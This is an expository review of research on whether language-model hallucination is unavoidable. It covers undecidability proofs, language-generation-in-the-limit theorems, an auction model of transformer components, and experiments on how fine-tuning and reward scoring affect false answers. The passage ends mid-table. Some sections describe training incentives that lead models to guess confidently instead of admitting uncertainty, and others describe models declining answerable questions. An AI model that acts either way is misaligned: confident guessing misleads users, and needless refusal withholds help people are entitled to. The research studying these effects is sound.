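In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever. Computer scientists call this question the halting problem and describe it as undecidable. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of asking a model whether some Python code with a complex loop will ever finish. A model that had to answer every such question would be wrong infinitely often. Many individual cases are easy, though, such as a loop that counts to ten and exits.

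Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), who work at a company called United We Care, apply undecidability much more widely in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*. They argue that every stage of a language model's operation has a non-zero probability of producing what they call structural hallucinations, and that no improvement in architecture, data or fact-checking can eliminate these. An ordinary question, such as "What is the capital of France?", is a good test of each step.

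They begin with training data, using an argument modelled on Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent and sufficiently powerful system of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable. Suppose a model outputs the statement that some true facts are missing from its training data. If the statement is false, the model has hallucinated. If it is true, nothing in the data can verify it, and Banerjee and colleagues count unverifiable output as hallucination too. But a true statement isn't a hallucination in the ordinary sense, so the second case fails. Their conclusion that no dataset contains every fact is correct, but for a much simpler reason: many facts are never written down. These gaps limit what a model can answer, but common facts, such as the capital of France, are in the data.

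Banerjee and colleagues next claim that a model can't reliably retrieve a fact even if its training data contain it. They represent the task as deciding whether a given machine accepts only the correct string, and try to show that a solution would also decide whether an arbitrary machine accepts a given string, which is undecidable. Their proof gives the wrong answer for a machine that accepts the correct string along with others, but one can repair it by first modifying the machine to reject all other strings. Even then, the result is about predicting the behaviour of arbitrary programs, which looking up a capital doesn't require. A table of capitals returns "Paris" for France every time. Banerjee and colleagues also let the dataset grow towards infinity, whereas real training data are finite.

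To cover the user's intent, they reuse the same formal problem, replacing facts with possible meanings. Their example is "What is the meaning of lead?", which could refer to a metal or to leadership. Such ambiguity causes errors, but it doesn't come from undecidability, since even a more powerful computer couldn't determine which meaning the user had in mind. The model can ask which one the user meant or explain both. The question about France is not ambiguous in this way.

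The central step in Banerjee and colleagues' argument concerns how a model generates its answer. They cite a result that transformers can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer. It follows that no program can decide, for every such model and prompt, whether the output will ever end. They infer that a model can't know what it will generate, so it might generate anything, including falsehoods. This argument has several problems when applied to a chatbot. Developers limit the length of responses, so every response ends. Even without a limit, a system that can't predict its output may still produce correct output, just as a calculator can display the right answer without predicting it. A system can also draft an answer and check it before showing it.

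A better argument for a non-zero probability is that chatbots often choose words partly at random. If "Lyon" has any probability of following "The capital of France is", a model will occasionally output it. But that probability can be extremely small, and a developer can remove this source of error by making the model always choose the most probable word.

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of research on hallucination, also cites Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The survey infers that a language model can't guarantee that its output is free of contradictions. Whether or not that follows, a model can name a capital correctly without such a guarantee, just as mathematicians can add correctly without being able to prove the consistency of arithmetic from within arithmetic.

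Finally, Banerjee and colleagues argue that fact-checking can't remove every error. They compare a model with an ideal one and count any difference between the two outputs as a hallucination, so "Paris" is a hallucination if the ideal model writes "Paris." with a full stop. But their setup allows a checker to copy the ideal model's answer. They reach a contradiction only by substituting arbitrary programs that, unlike a checker with an atlas, may never give an answer.

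Banerjee and colleagues illustrate all five claims with one prompt. It asks for a five-word sentence, preceded by a note that five words remain, preceded by another note, and so on for as long as possible. The complete answer would have to begin infinitely far back, so no model could write it. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all produced something else. An appropriate response would have explained that the task has no end, so the failures show that these models attempted an impossible task without pointing this out. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which also concludes that hallucination is inevitable, interprets their argument as being more about detecting hallucinations than about how models produce answers.

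### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suzuki and colleagues accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it. In their version, every computable model errs on some question under the same standard of correct answers. No program could supply all the correct answers, because it would itself be a computable model that never erred. They also allow a question to have many acceptable answers instead of exactly one, and an acceptable answer to an unsolvable question can explain why it is unsolvable. For the continuum hypothesis, a question about the sizes of infinite sets, an acceptable answer would be that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove it.

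Xu and colleagues leave out probability. Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of hallucination can approach zero under three conditions. The training questions must be independent random draws from the same distribution as users' questions. Each must come with an acceptable answer, although Suzuki and colleagues note that it is essentially enough if the most frequent answer is acceptable. There must also be enough examples. The probability approaches zero as the data grow, even if a developer knows nothing about the lengths of users' questions. But to know in advance how much data a given target requires, the developer must know something about those lengths, such as that at least 99% of questions are below a certain length.

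The proof uses a deliberately crude method that memorises every question and answer in the training data and returns a blank for any question it hasn't seen. Long questions are rare, so failing on them adds little to the method's overall failure rate. There are only finitely many short questions, so with enough data it will have seen nearly all the ones people commonly ask.

The amount of data required is enormous. Suppose that questions use 26 letters and a space, and that 99.5% of them are no more than ten characters long. The formula in the proof then implies that about 45 quintillion examples would guarantee, with 99% confidence, a failure rate of around 1%. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth without further assumptions. With too few examples, every method has some combination of truths and users on which it fails at least half the time on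 average. They stress that real models shouldn't need so much data, because models can use regularities in language that they leave out of their proof.

The memorising program also never states a falsehood, provided that its training answers are true. Suzuki and colleagues count its blanks as hallucinations, but a user would regard them as abstentions. In ordinary terms, their theorem shows that a system that avoids falsehoods can, with enough data, answer nearly everything people ask. The system is a direct counterexample to the claim that computability alone makes hallucination permanent, although nobody could build it in practice.

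As with very long inputs, the diagonal construction can produce infinitely many errors that users rarely encounter. In the strengthened construction, model number 21 must err on Question 21 and every later question. If half of all users ask Question 1, a quarter ask Question 2, an eighth ask Question 3, and so on, those errors affect only 1/2²⁰ of what users ask, or about one question in a million. If most users asked Question 21 or later instead, the same model would err most of the time. The theorem holds in both cases because it doesn't depend on what people ask.

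Suzuki and colleagues compare such errors to those that engineers accept in data compression. Under Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, a code can ignore a very large number of possible messages if their combined probability is tiny. The researchers grant that some applications may be less tolerant of errors. They conclude that where hallucination causes trouble in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, including any limits on computing time. This is compatible with the statistical bound for base models, in which errors result from facts missing from the training data.

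### The open-world argument

The first of the three conditions is the hardest to satisfy, because people's questions and the facts about the world both change. Bowen Xu of Temple University builds a separate case for inevitability on this point in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025). Xu accepts that more data can make hallucination rare in a closed world, where future questions resemble past ones. In an open world, however, a system faces unlimited time, space and tasks, and nothing guarantees that patterns from its past will hold.

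Bertrand Russell's turkey illustrates the problem. It is fed at the same hour every day and concludes that it always will be, but one day it is slaughtered instead. Bowen Xu supports the point with the "No Free Lunch" theorem from machine learning, by which no learning method outperforms all others without assumptions about the problems it will face. Two models might fit the training data equally well but disagree about a new case, and the data alone can't determine which is right.

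On this basis, Bowen Xu distinguishes two types of hallucination. In the first, a model contradicts a fact from its training data, which developers can in principle correct because those data are finite. In the second, it generalises wrongly to something new, which they can't rule out. Outdated knowledge is neither type. A model that named Chang'an as China's capital because its information was centuries old would give the user a confident falsehood, but Bowen Xu would call it out of date rather than hallucinating.

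Bowen Xu reaches a conclusion similar to that of Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli but rejects much of their reasoning. Bowen Xu compares a truth function chosen to contradict a model to a tester who asks for 1 + 1, marks 2 as wrong and insists on 3, then changes the answer to 4 once the model has learned 3, and argues that errors in such a world reveal little about the model. A second objection is that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so there are finitely many, and a large enough dataset could in theory cover them all. Bowen Xu also objects to treating "I don't know" as simply wrong.

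Even so, Bowen Xu doesn't think that abstention solves the problem, because an intelligent system should answer questions beyond those it has memorised. If someone tells it that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x*, it should work out 1 × 2. This example only weakly supports the objection, because the answer follows with certainty from the two statements. A system could give it without risk and still abstain when asked for a stranger's birthday. Predictions and informal judgements are harder cases, because the evidence supports an answer without guaranteeing it. A system that abstained on all of those would be of little use for many purposes.

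Bowen Xu goes further, arguing that systems that decide when to abstain also learn from a finite set of examples and will eventually encounter a case unlike any of them. This applies both to a second model trained to detect the first one's errors and to a model's own estimate of which questions it can answer. The memorising program avoids this problem because it can check exactly which questions it has memorised, but it can't generalise at all.

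Unlike the diagonal argument, this gives a reason to expect errors on ordinary questions in a changing world, but it doesn't show how often they will occur. Models could make very few errors even without a guarantee, and the "No Free Lunch" theorem compares methods across all conceivable problems, whereas the real world is regular enough for people and machines to learn from experience. Proving the permanence claim would require showing that models can't recognise unfamiliar questions well enough to keep errors rare while still answering most of what people ask. Bowen Xu doesn't attempt this, and accepts that developers can often make hallucinations rare or negligible in sufficiently restricted domains.

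## Proofs that truthfulness trades off against other goals

A model can easily avoid falsehoods if it doesn't have to be useful. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives the example of a model that only ever outputs "I am a language model". The claim that language models will always hallucinate therefore depends on what they must give up to stop, and several groups have tried to prove that they must give up something important. Much of this work grew out of a theorem with an encouraging conclusion.

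### Valid output without knowing the rules

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between an algorithm and an adversary. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences or all true statements of some kind. The algorithm has a list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the algorithm must output a string that the adversary hasn't yet shown. The output is valid if it belongs to the chosen language, but nobody tells the algorithm whether it does, and the adversary never shows it an invalid string. The algorithm "generates in the limit" if, from some point on, all its outputs are valid.

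Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable collection of candidates, meaning any finite or infinite collection that one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. The result was surprising because Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that a similar task, eventually identifying which candidate the adversary chose, is impossible in general.

A small example shows why generating from a language is easier than identifying it. Suppose the candidate languages are all positive whole numbers, the even numbers and the multiples of four. The adversary shows 4, 12 and 20, which belong to all three. The algorithm can safely output 8, because 8 also belongs to all three. If it keeps to multiples of four, it will never make an error and never need to identify the true language.

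An infinite list may have no smallest candidate to choose. Using each candidate in turn until an example contradicts it can also fail. If the first candidate is the set of all whole numbers and the true language is the even numbers, no example will ever contradict that candidate.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan instead look for candidates that fit all the examples so far and lie entirely inside every earlier candidate that also fits. Suppose the true language is number 50 on the list. Each of the 49 earlier candidates either contains the whole true language or lacks at least one of its strings. If a candidate lacks a string, the adversary must eventually show one that it lacks, which eliminates it. After finitely many steps, all the earlier candidates that remain contain the true language, so the true language passes the test. Any later candidate that passes must then lie inside the true language.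 The algorithm examines more of the list at each step and generates from the last candidate that passes, so its outputs are eventually all valid.

The algorithm never detects that it has reached this stage, and for infinite lists the theorem gives no advance limit on how long this takes. As the algorithm moves to smaller and smaller candidates, its outputs may also come from a shrinking part of the true language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early errors to hallucination and its later narrowness to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They left open whether any algorithm could avoid both problems.

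### The price of covering everything

In the example with three candidates, the adversary has so far shown only multiples of four. The model can choose to cover any of the three candidates, with these consequences:

| What the model covers | If the truth is multiples of four | If the truth is even numbers | If the truth is all whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of four | Complete and valid | Misses half | Misses three quarters |
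| Even numbers | Half its range is invalid | Complete and valid | Misses half |
| All whole numbers | Three quarters of its range is invalid | Half its range is invalid | Complete and valid |

With only three candidates, the conflict is temporary. The model can cover the smallest candidate that fits the examples so far and switch to a larger one when a new example doesn't fit. If the correct candidate is the even numbers, the adversary must eventually show an even number that isn't a multiple of four.

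The conflict can become permanent when the list is infinite. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) discusses a collection in which the true language is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upwards. Generating valid output is trivial, because any number larger than those already shown is valid. But covering the whole language is impossible, as shown by a strategy that Kleinberg and Mullainathan use to explain Gold's result. An adversary shows the model 0, 1, 2 and so on until the model covers exactly the integers from 0 upwards, which it must eventually do because that may be the true language. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the model's range begins at −1, then shows −2, and so on. If this continues forever, every integer appears, so the true language is all the integers, but the model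 has repeatedly settled on ranges that omit infinitely many of them.

Kalavasis and two colleagues, all at Yale, proved that a model can eventually cover the whole language without invalid output only if an algorithm could identify the languages in the collection. Few interesting infinite collections meet that condition. They first proved that the task is impossible for all other collections when a program can check which outputs a model could produce, as it can for any system that generates text one token at a time. If such a model covered the true language exactly, checking whether it could produce a string would show whether that string was valid. Being able to tell valid strings from invalid ones is enough to identify the language, so the model can't exist where identification is impossible. Their second paper extends the theorem to all generators. Letting the model omit a finite number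 of valid strings helps with some collections, but not if the model must also eventually stop changing.

These theorems count a string as part of a model's range if the model gives it any probability. A developer could therefore take a model that generates only valid strings and make it output a random string once in a trillion times. That model could produce every valid string, and it would hallucinate at most once in a trillion outputs. Such breadth would be almost worthless in practice, but the example shows that the theorem is about whether a model hallucinates at all, not how often. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open the question of how much of the true distribution a model must miss if it is allowed to hallucinate at a given rate.

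The theorem also assumes that the model learns only from valid examples. If it also sees invalid examples labelled as such, it can eventually achieve both goals for every countable collection. In the example with the integers, learning that 0 is valid and −1 is not would immediately show where the language begins. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore treat their result as an argument for human feedback in post-training, not as a dead end. But real feedback covers only a small sample of possible falsehoods, so the result with labelled examples shows what is possible in principle rather than what current methods achieve.

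### Covering part of the language

In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Kleinberg and Fan Wei replaced the demanding standard of full coverage with density, a measure of how much of the true language an algorithm covers. Density is the share of the language's first *n* strings, listed in a fixed order, that the algorithm ever outputs, as *n* grows. They later proved that a single algorithm can reach a density of at least one half for every countable collection of languages while eventually producing only valid strings.

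One half is the best possible guarantee in this game, even for an algorithm that knows the language from the start, because the adversary can show strings before the algorithm outputs them. If the algorithm could output nine strings for every one it saw, the limit would be 90%. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei conclude that validity and breadth are compatible by this measure.

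Their result doesn't contradict the theorem about full coverage, because density counts everything the algorithm outputs over an endless run. In the example with the integers, an algorithm can output lower numbers as the adversary reveals how far down the language goes. But at any moment, it must avoid every number below the lowest it has seen. A released model that has stopped learning is limited to what it could safely output when it stopped.

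An algorithm could also output half of all valid strings and still neglect a whole topic or style, which an average would not show. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore require coverage in every sufficiently large region. When the strings lie along a line, the best coverage that can be guaranteed for a language can be anything from zero to one half, depending on the other candidate languages, but one algorithm achieves the best guarantee for every candidate. When the strings have two or more coordinates, as in the numerical representations inside language models, some collections of languages have no single best algorithm. An algorithm that does as well as possible if one language is the true one does less well than it could if another is, so a designer has to choose which to favour.

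### Accepting a certain rate of errors

An algorithm that may keep making occasional errors can succeed in some cases where one that must eventually stop making them cannot. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) allows infinitely many errors but limits their share. An algorithm "β-generates" a collection of languages if, in the long run, it errs on at most a share β of its turns, whichever language the adversary picks from the collection and whatever order it presents the strings in. The adversary may not repeat strings, since it could otherwise raise the error rate by withholding new examples. The algorithm may use unlimited computing power.

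Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm already handles every countable collection of languages with finitely many errors, so the new theorems concern uncountable collections, whose languages can't all be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. The simplest of these collections resembles a road that splits in two at every junction, forever. Along any route, the first junction has one string, the second has two, the third has three, and so on. Each language consists of all the strings along one endless route.

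Once the adversary shows one string from a junction, the other strings there must also be valid, so the algorithm can output any that the adversary hasn't shown. When the adversary shows the last one, the algorithm has to guess which way the route continues, and the adversary can then choose the other way. The adversary can therefore force an error at every junction, so the errors never stop, but their share of all turns approaches zero. It is about 2% after 100 junctions (100 errors in 5,050 turns) and about 0.2% after 1,000.

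Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for every β above 0 and up to 1, there is a collection for which the lowest error rate any algorithm can achieve is β. An extreme case is the collection of all infinite sets of positive whole numbers, where the algorithm is never right because the adversary can always pick a number larger than any that either player has mentioned.

Accepting more errors doesn't always increase breadth. For one of their collections, an algorithm can generate with only finitely many errors, but its outputs have zero density in the true language. No algorithm can guarantee a higher density for that collection, even if it may err on every turn. They also show that for any error rate above zero and any density up to one half, some collection has that rate as its lowest possible error rate and that density as its best.

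These lower bounds on error rates apply to collections that the researchers built for the proofs, with an adversary choosing the examples. The proofs don't establish what β would be for English or for facts about the world. They also require the algorithm to output a string on every turn. If it could stay silent after the last string at each junction, it would never make an error on the branching road, and it would be silent on only 2% of its turns after 100 junctions. In the collection of all infinite sets, however, it would have to stay silent forever to be sure of avoiding errors. How often an algorithm must stay silent to avoid errors depends on how much the examples reveal about the rest of the language.

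### Saying something new

That dependence explains why Das and Srivastava, who assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, reach a much less favourable conclusion. In the example with the integers, by contrast, seeing 3 guarantees that 4 is valid. Das and Srivastava also assume that the world contains at most *K* facts, which are rare among all possible statements. Let *U* be the set of statements missing from the training data, and |*U*| their number. The innovation rate is the total probability that a model gives to statements in *U*. The general form of their bound holds for any δ between *K*/|*U*| and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

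hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K*/(δ|*U*|))

The hallucination rate can't exceed the innovation rate either, because all the training statements are true in this setting. The two rates are therefore almost equal when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. The formula has no separate term for the amount of training data, so training on more text doesn't remove the bound for a model that keeps making new statements at the same rate.

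Das and Srivastava also prove a far weaker bound that holds with even greater certainty. With probability at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by *K* + 1. If there are a million facts (*K*) and a model innovates in 10% of its output, this guarantees only about one hallucination in ten million outputs.

Their definition of a fact is also narrower than the ordinary one. Under it, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text can produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that never appears in Wikipedia would count as a hallucination.

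### An auction inside the model

Michal Karpowicz of the Samsung AI Center in Warsaw locates the trade-off in how a model combines what it already knows. The argument in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for groups whose members have private information and interests of their own. Karpowicz treats the components of a language model as bidders in an auction. They include attention heads, the parts of the network that pick out relevant earlier words. Each component has its own knowledge, values some answers more than others, and makes or receives payments in an internal currency. Ideally, the auction would have four properties:

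- Truthfulness: each component does best by reporting its knowledge accurately, whatever the others report.
- Semantic information conservation: the payments add up to zero, which Karpowicz interprets as a ban on creating information from nothing.
- Relevant-source participation: a component with relevant knowledge never loses by taking part.
- Knowledge-constrained optimality: the answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

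Karpowicz proves that no auction can have all four properties when the components "contest" the relevant knowledge. In the simplest version of the model, this means they all share at least one relevant fact. The theorem also assumes that the components' knowledge is statistically independent and that the value they assign to answers varies smoothly with their knowledge.

The proof relies on a theorem by the economists Green and Laffont, which largely fixes the payments in any auction that is truthful and selects the best answer. With two components, the payments balance only if the total credit they earn is the sum of two amounts, each depending on one component's report alone. Suppose each component can reveal or withhold one fact, and the credit equals the number of different facts in the answer. If the components know different facts, each adds 1 to the credit by revealing its fact, so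 the credit is the sum of two such amounts. If they know the same fact, the credit is 1 whether one or both reveal it. Each component's amount would have to be 1 when it reveals the fact, which would make the total 2 when both do, so the payments don't balance.

In that example, however, both components supply the same true fact, and the answer states it correctly even though information isn't conserved. Karpowicz acknowledges that the theorem doesn't prove that an answer must be false. Failing to conserve information means that the combined answer carries more confidence than the components supplied, according to a chosen accounting rule. In a related result about a simplified transformer, dividing the network into different components changes the size of this excess but not the output.

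A deployed model doesn't need all four properties. An auction house loses money if it pays out more than it takes in, but a language model has no such loss to avoid. Karpowicz also notes that the proof never uses participation, and that the payments can balance if honesty only has to be each component's best policy on average. They can also balance if a single answer can express all the relevant truth. It is unclear how well the auction describes a real network, since developers adjust all the network's components together to reduce a single measure of error. Karpowicz leaves experimental tests of the theorems to later work.

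### What a useful assistant could give up

Karpowicz's own example shows how small the sacrifice can be. A user asks about the outcome of talks between two countries in February 2025. The model knows that the talks took place and that one country wanted a trade agreement, but not how the talks ended. It could invent an agreement that cut tariffs by 15%, or it could say that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it doesn't know the outcome. The second answer contains no falsehood and withholds nothing useful that the model knows. Karpowicz objects to it only because users may find it irritating and unsatisfying.

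An assistant can also give up much of its breadth when answering factual questions. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia needs one correct answer, and the model doesn't have to be able to produce every true sentence about Canberra to give it. Losing breadth would matter more to someone who wants unusual ideas or asks about a neglected topic. But fiction doesn't present its inventions as fact, so an assistant could write varied stories while making only factual claims it can support.

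A user loses little when an assistant abstains on arbitrary facts such as birthdays, but more when it abstains on medical diagnoses and forecasts, where a guess is useful. In those cases the assistant could still answer, but less confidently, for example by saying that a diagnosis is likely but that a test is needed to confirm it. If it judged its uncertainty well, the user would still benefit from its best guess, but would lose the reassurance of a definite answer. Karpowicz observes that both training objectives and human preferences favour complete stories.

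## Controlled experiments on training and scoring

Researchers can test whether training makes models more likely to invent facts confidently. They change one thing, such as how often facts recur in the training text or how many points a model gets for declining to answer, keep everything else the same, and count the model's false statements. Most of these experiments use small models because training a large one many times is expensive.

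### Varying how many facts appear once

Kalai and Vempala's lower bound implies that a model should hallucinate more when more of its training facts appear only once, and that it can hallucinate less if it is miscalibrated. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) of the University of Pennsylvania varied both the share of facts that appear only once and the degree of miscalibration.

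Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence by looking only at the item before it. These are far too crude for a chatbot, but they need so little compute that thousands can be trained. The training examples came from the film database IMDb, and each listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Miao and Kearns copied each fact a random number of times, using a distribution that gives a few facts very many copies and most facts only a few. They controlled the singleton rate by changing the shape of this distribution. They then drew 10,000 examples from the resulting set, trained a model on them and had it generate 10,000 statements.

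As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows a hallucination rate below the singleton rate because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Models that used more of the preceding text hallucinated less, but the relationship stayed the same.

Miao and Kearns then held the singleton rate fixed and deliberately miscalibrated the models. Training a bigram model means counting which item follows which, so they picked some training examples and counted them twice. The model became overconfident about those examples and generated them more often. Double-counting 312 examples, about 6% of a training set of 5,000, halved hallucination in some cases. Double-counting the whole set had no effect, because it left the proportions unchanged.

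They repeated the experiment with fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned two versions of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2, all small transformers, on 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, fewer singletons meant fewer hallucinations. In one run, with the smallest T5 and a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each, starting two-thirds of the way through training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, while the model completed facts about the people about as accurately as before. Without the repetition, accuracy continued to improve slowly but hallucination stayed high.

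The effect of repeating examples depended on the type of network. In both GPT-2 models, repeating them late in training increased hallucination, but repeating them at the start reduced it by 8–10%. Today's chatbots resemble GPT-2 more than T5 in design, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how repetition would affect them. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts too often, and that heavy repetition could make it worse at learning general rules such as those of arithmetic.

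These results support the rate claim's central idea, that hallucination increases with the share of facts seen once, but they don't test the exact formula. Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the relationship varied with the type of model, its size and the data, so they examined only its direction. They also didn't pretrain a large model from scratch, the situation the theorem is usually taken to describe. The journal that published the work in February 2026 lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which matches the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala.

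*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) extends the idea to newer models, including Llama and Ministral. It trains them further on text about 50 pairs of fictional people, varying how unequally the text covers the two people in each pair. The models then answer questions that fit only one person in the pair. In all nine training runs, the model's preference between the two people shifted more when coverage was more unequal, but the average effect was about ten times as large in Ministral as in Llama. How often a fact appears therefore matters in newer models too.

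### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

By 2024, many researchers suspected that developers were teaching models to hallucinate by accident. If the sample conversations used in post-training contain facts that a model never learned in pretraining, the model may learn to give answers that it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), from the Technion and Google Research, tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

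They first tested which facts PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, already knew. They asked it each question in ten differently worded prompts, and collected its top answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. If none of these 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the resulting models on questions about other facts, so correct answers had to come from pretraining.

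The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its answers to other questions were worse. A simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *k* − 8.3 × *u*

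Here, accuracy is in percentage points, *k* is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts that the model had learned to answer, and *u* is the share made up of unknown facts that it had learned to answer. Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known fact raised it.

Fine-tuning also made the model worse at recalling facts it had known well. In one run, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on facts it didn't know. After 50 passes through the training data, it correctly answered 56% of the test questions on which its top answer had always been right before fine-tuning.

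Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented much of this. After 50 passes over a training set of half known and half unknown facts, the original model answered every test question, getting 38.8% right and 61.2% wrong. The model trained on the relabelled data answered 55.6% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all questions, its accuracy was about 34% and its error rate about 21%, so it made about a third as many errors while its accuracy was less than five percentage points lower.

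A 2024 finding by Kang and colleagues, described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), suggests why this helps. They found that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions the way its fine-tuning examples responded to questions it couldn't answer. It gives confident answers if those examples did, and tends to say "I don't know" if they said that.

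Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on short factual questions, and they caution that their remedies may not work for longer texts. They report that Meta's developers applied the lesson to Llama 3 by matching its fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate sample answers. Reinforcement learning and benchmarks instead score the model's own answers, so whether guessing improves the score depends on the scoring rules.

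Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess scores *p* points on average, which is better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer, because some answer must be right and so at least one possible answer has a chance of scoring. They point out that the same applies to a model that can search the web, since guessing still gives a higher average score than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

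A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose an error costs *L* points. A guess then earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

| Penalty for an error (*L*) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

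A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and an error earns nothing, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Even a small penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Of the two imaginary models described earlier, the first answered 64 questions out of 100 correctly and 36 wrongly, and the second answered 60 correctly and abstained on the rest. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, the first model scores 28 and the second scores 60. Any penalty above one-ninth of a point would put the second model ahead, because only 4 of the first model's 40 guesses were right.

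Deducting marks for wrong answers, and telling students so in advance, is a much older practice than language models. Several national exams have done it, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

### Changing only the reward

Because reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring answers more likely, a model should learn to stop abstaining if abstentions score no better than errors.

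Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that this happens. They trained four open models on problems from mathematics competitions, with one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, and then tested them on problems that could not be answered. One problem asks which number was erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers. It gives the average of the remaining numbers, but not where the list starts or how long it is. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

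Before this training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model declined 30% of the unanswerable problems in one test set. Afterwards it declined 8%, even though it had been told to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Shi and colleagues then repeated the training, replacing 10% of the original problems with unanswerable ones and giving a point for declining them. This time the model declined 85% of the unanswerable problems in the test set. Two other models improved by similar amounts, but the smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

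This lowered accuracy on solvable problems, usually by no more than five percentage points but by as many as ten on one small test. The effect also extended beyond mathematics. The same Qwen model went from declining 9% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, to declining 99%. But Shi and colleagues tested answerable questions only in mathematics, so the model may also have started to decline factual questions it could have answered.

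In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues at the University of Virginia, Meta and the University of Washington tested models on ordinary factual questions. They trained the same model twice and changed only the reward. One version received +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The other was scored the same way, except that it received 0 for an abstention. The table gives the results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of questions that it had to answer from memory.

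| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Abstentions scored as errors | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Abstentions scored 0, errors −1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Scoring abstentions as errors made the model somewhat more accurate but eliminated abstention, so it hallucinated more. Scoring abstentions separately from errors cut the original error rate by more than half and reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point. The second model, Qwen2.5-7B, followed the same pattern but lost about four percentage points of accuracy.

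The training method explains the difference. It compares each answer with other answers the model gives to the same question. If a false answer and "I don't know" both score −1, training favours neither. If "I don't know" scores 0, it beats the false answer and becomes more likely. But when one of the answers is correct, "I don't know" scores below it and becomes less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain mainly on questions it can't get right.

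When Wei and colleagues also gave the Llama model relevant documents to read, scoring abstention separately raised accuracy from 37.7% to 44.4% and cut the error rate from 54.1% to 18.8%. The version that lost a point for abstaining reached a higher accuracy of 52.2%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen it, but it was wrong on nearly all the other questions.

The size of the reward mattered too. On one set of questions with documents, they tried three different scores for abstaining:

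| Score for abstaining | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 19.4% | 24.0% |
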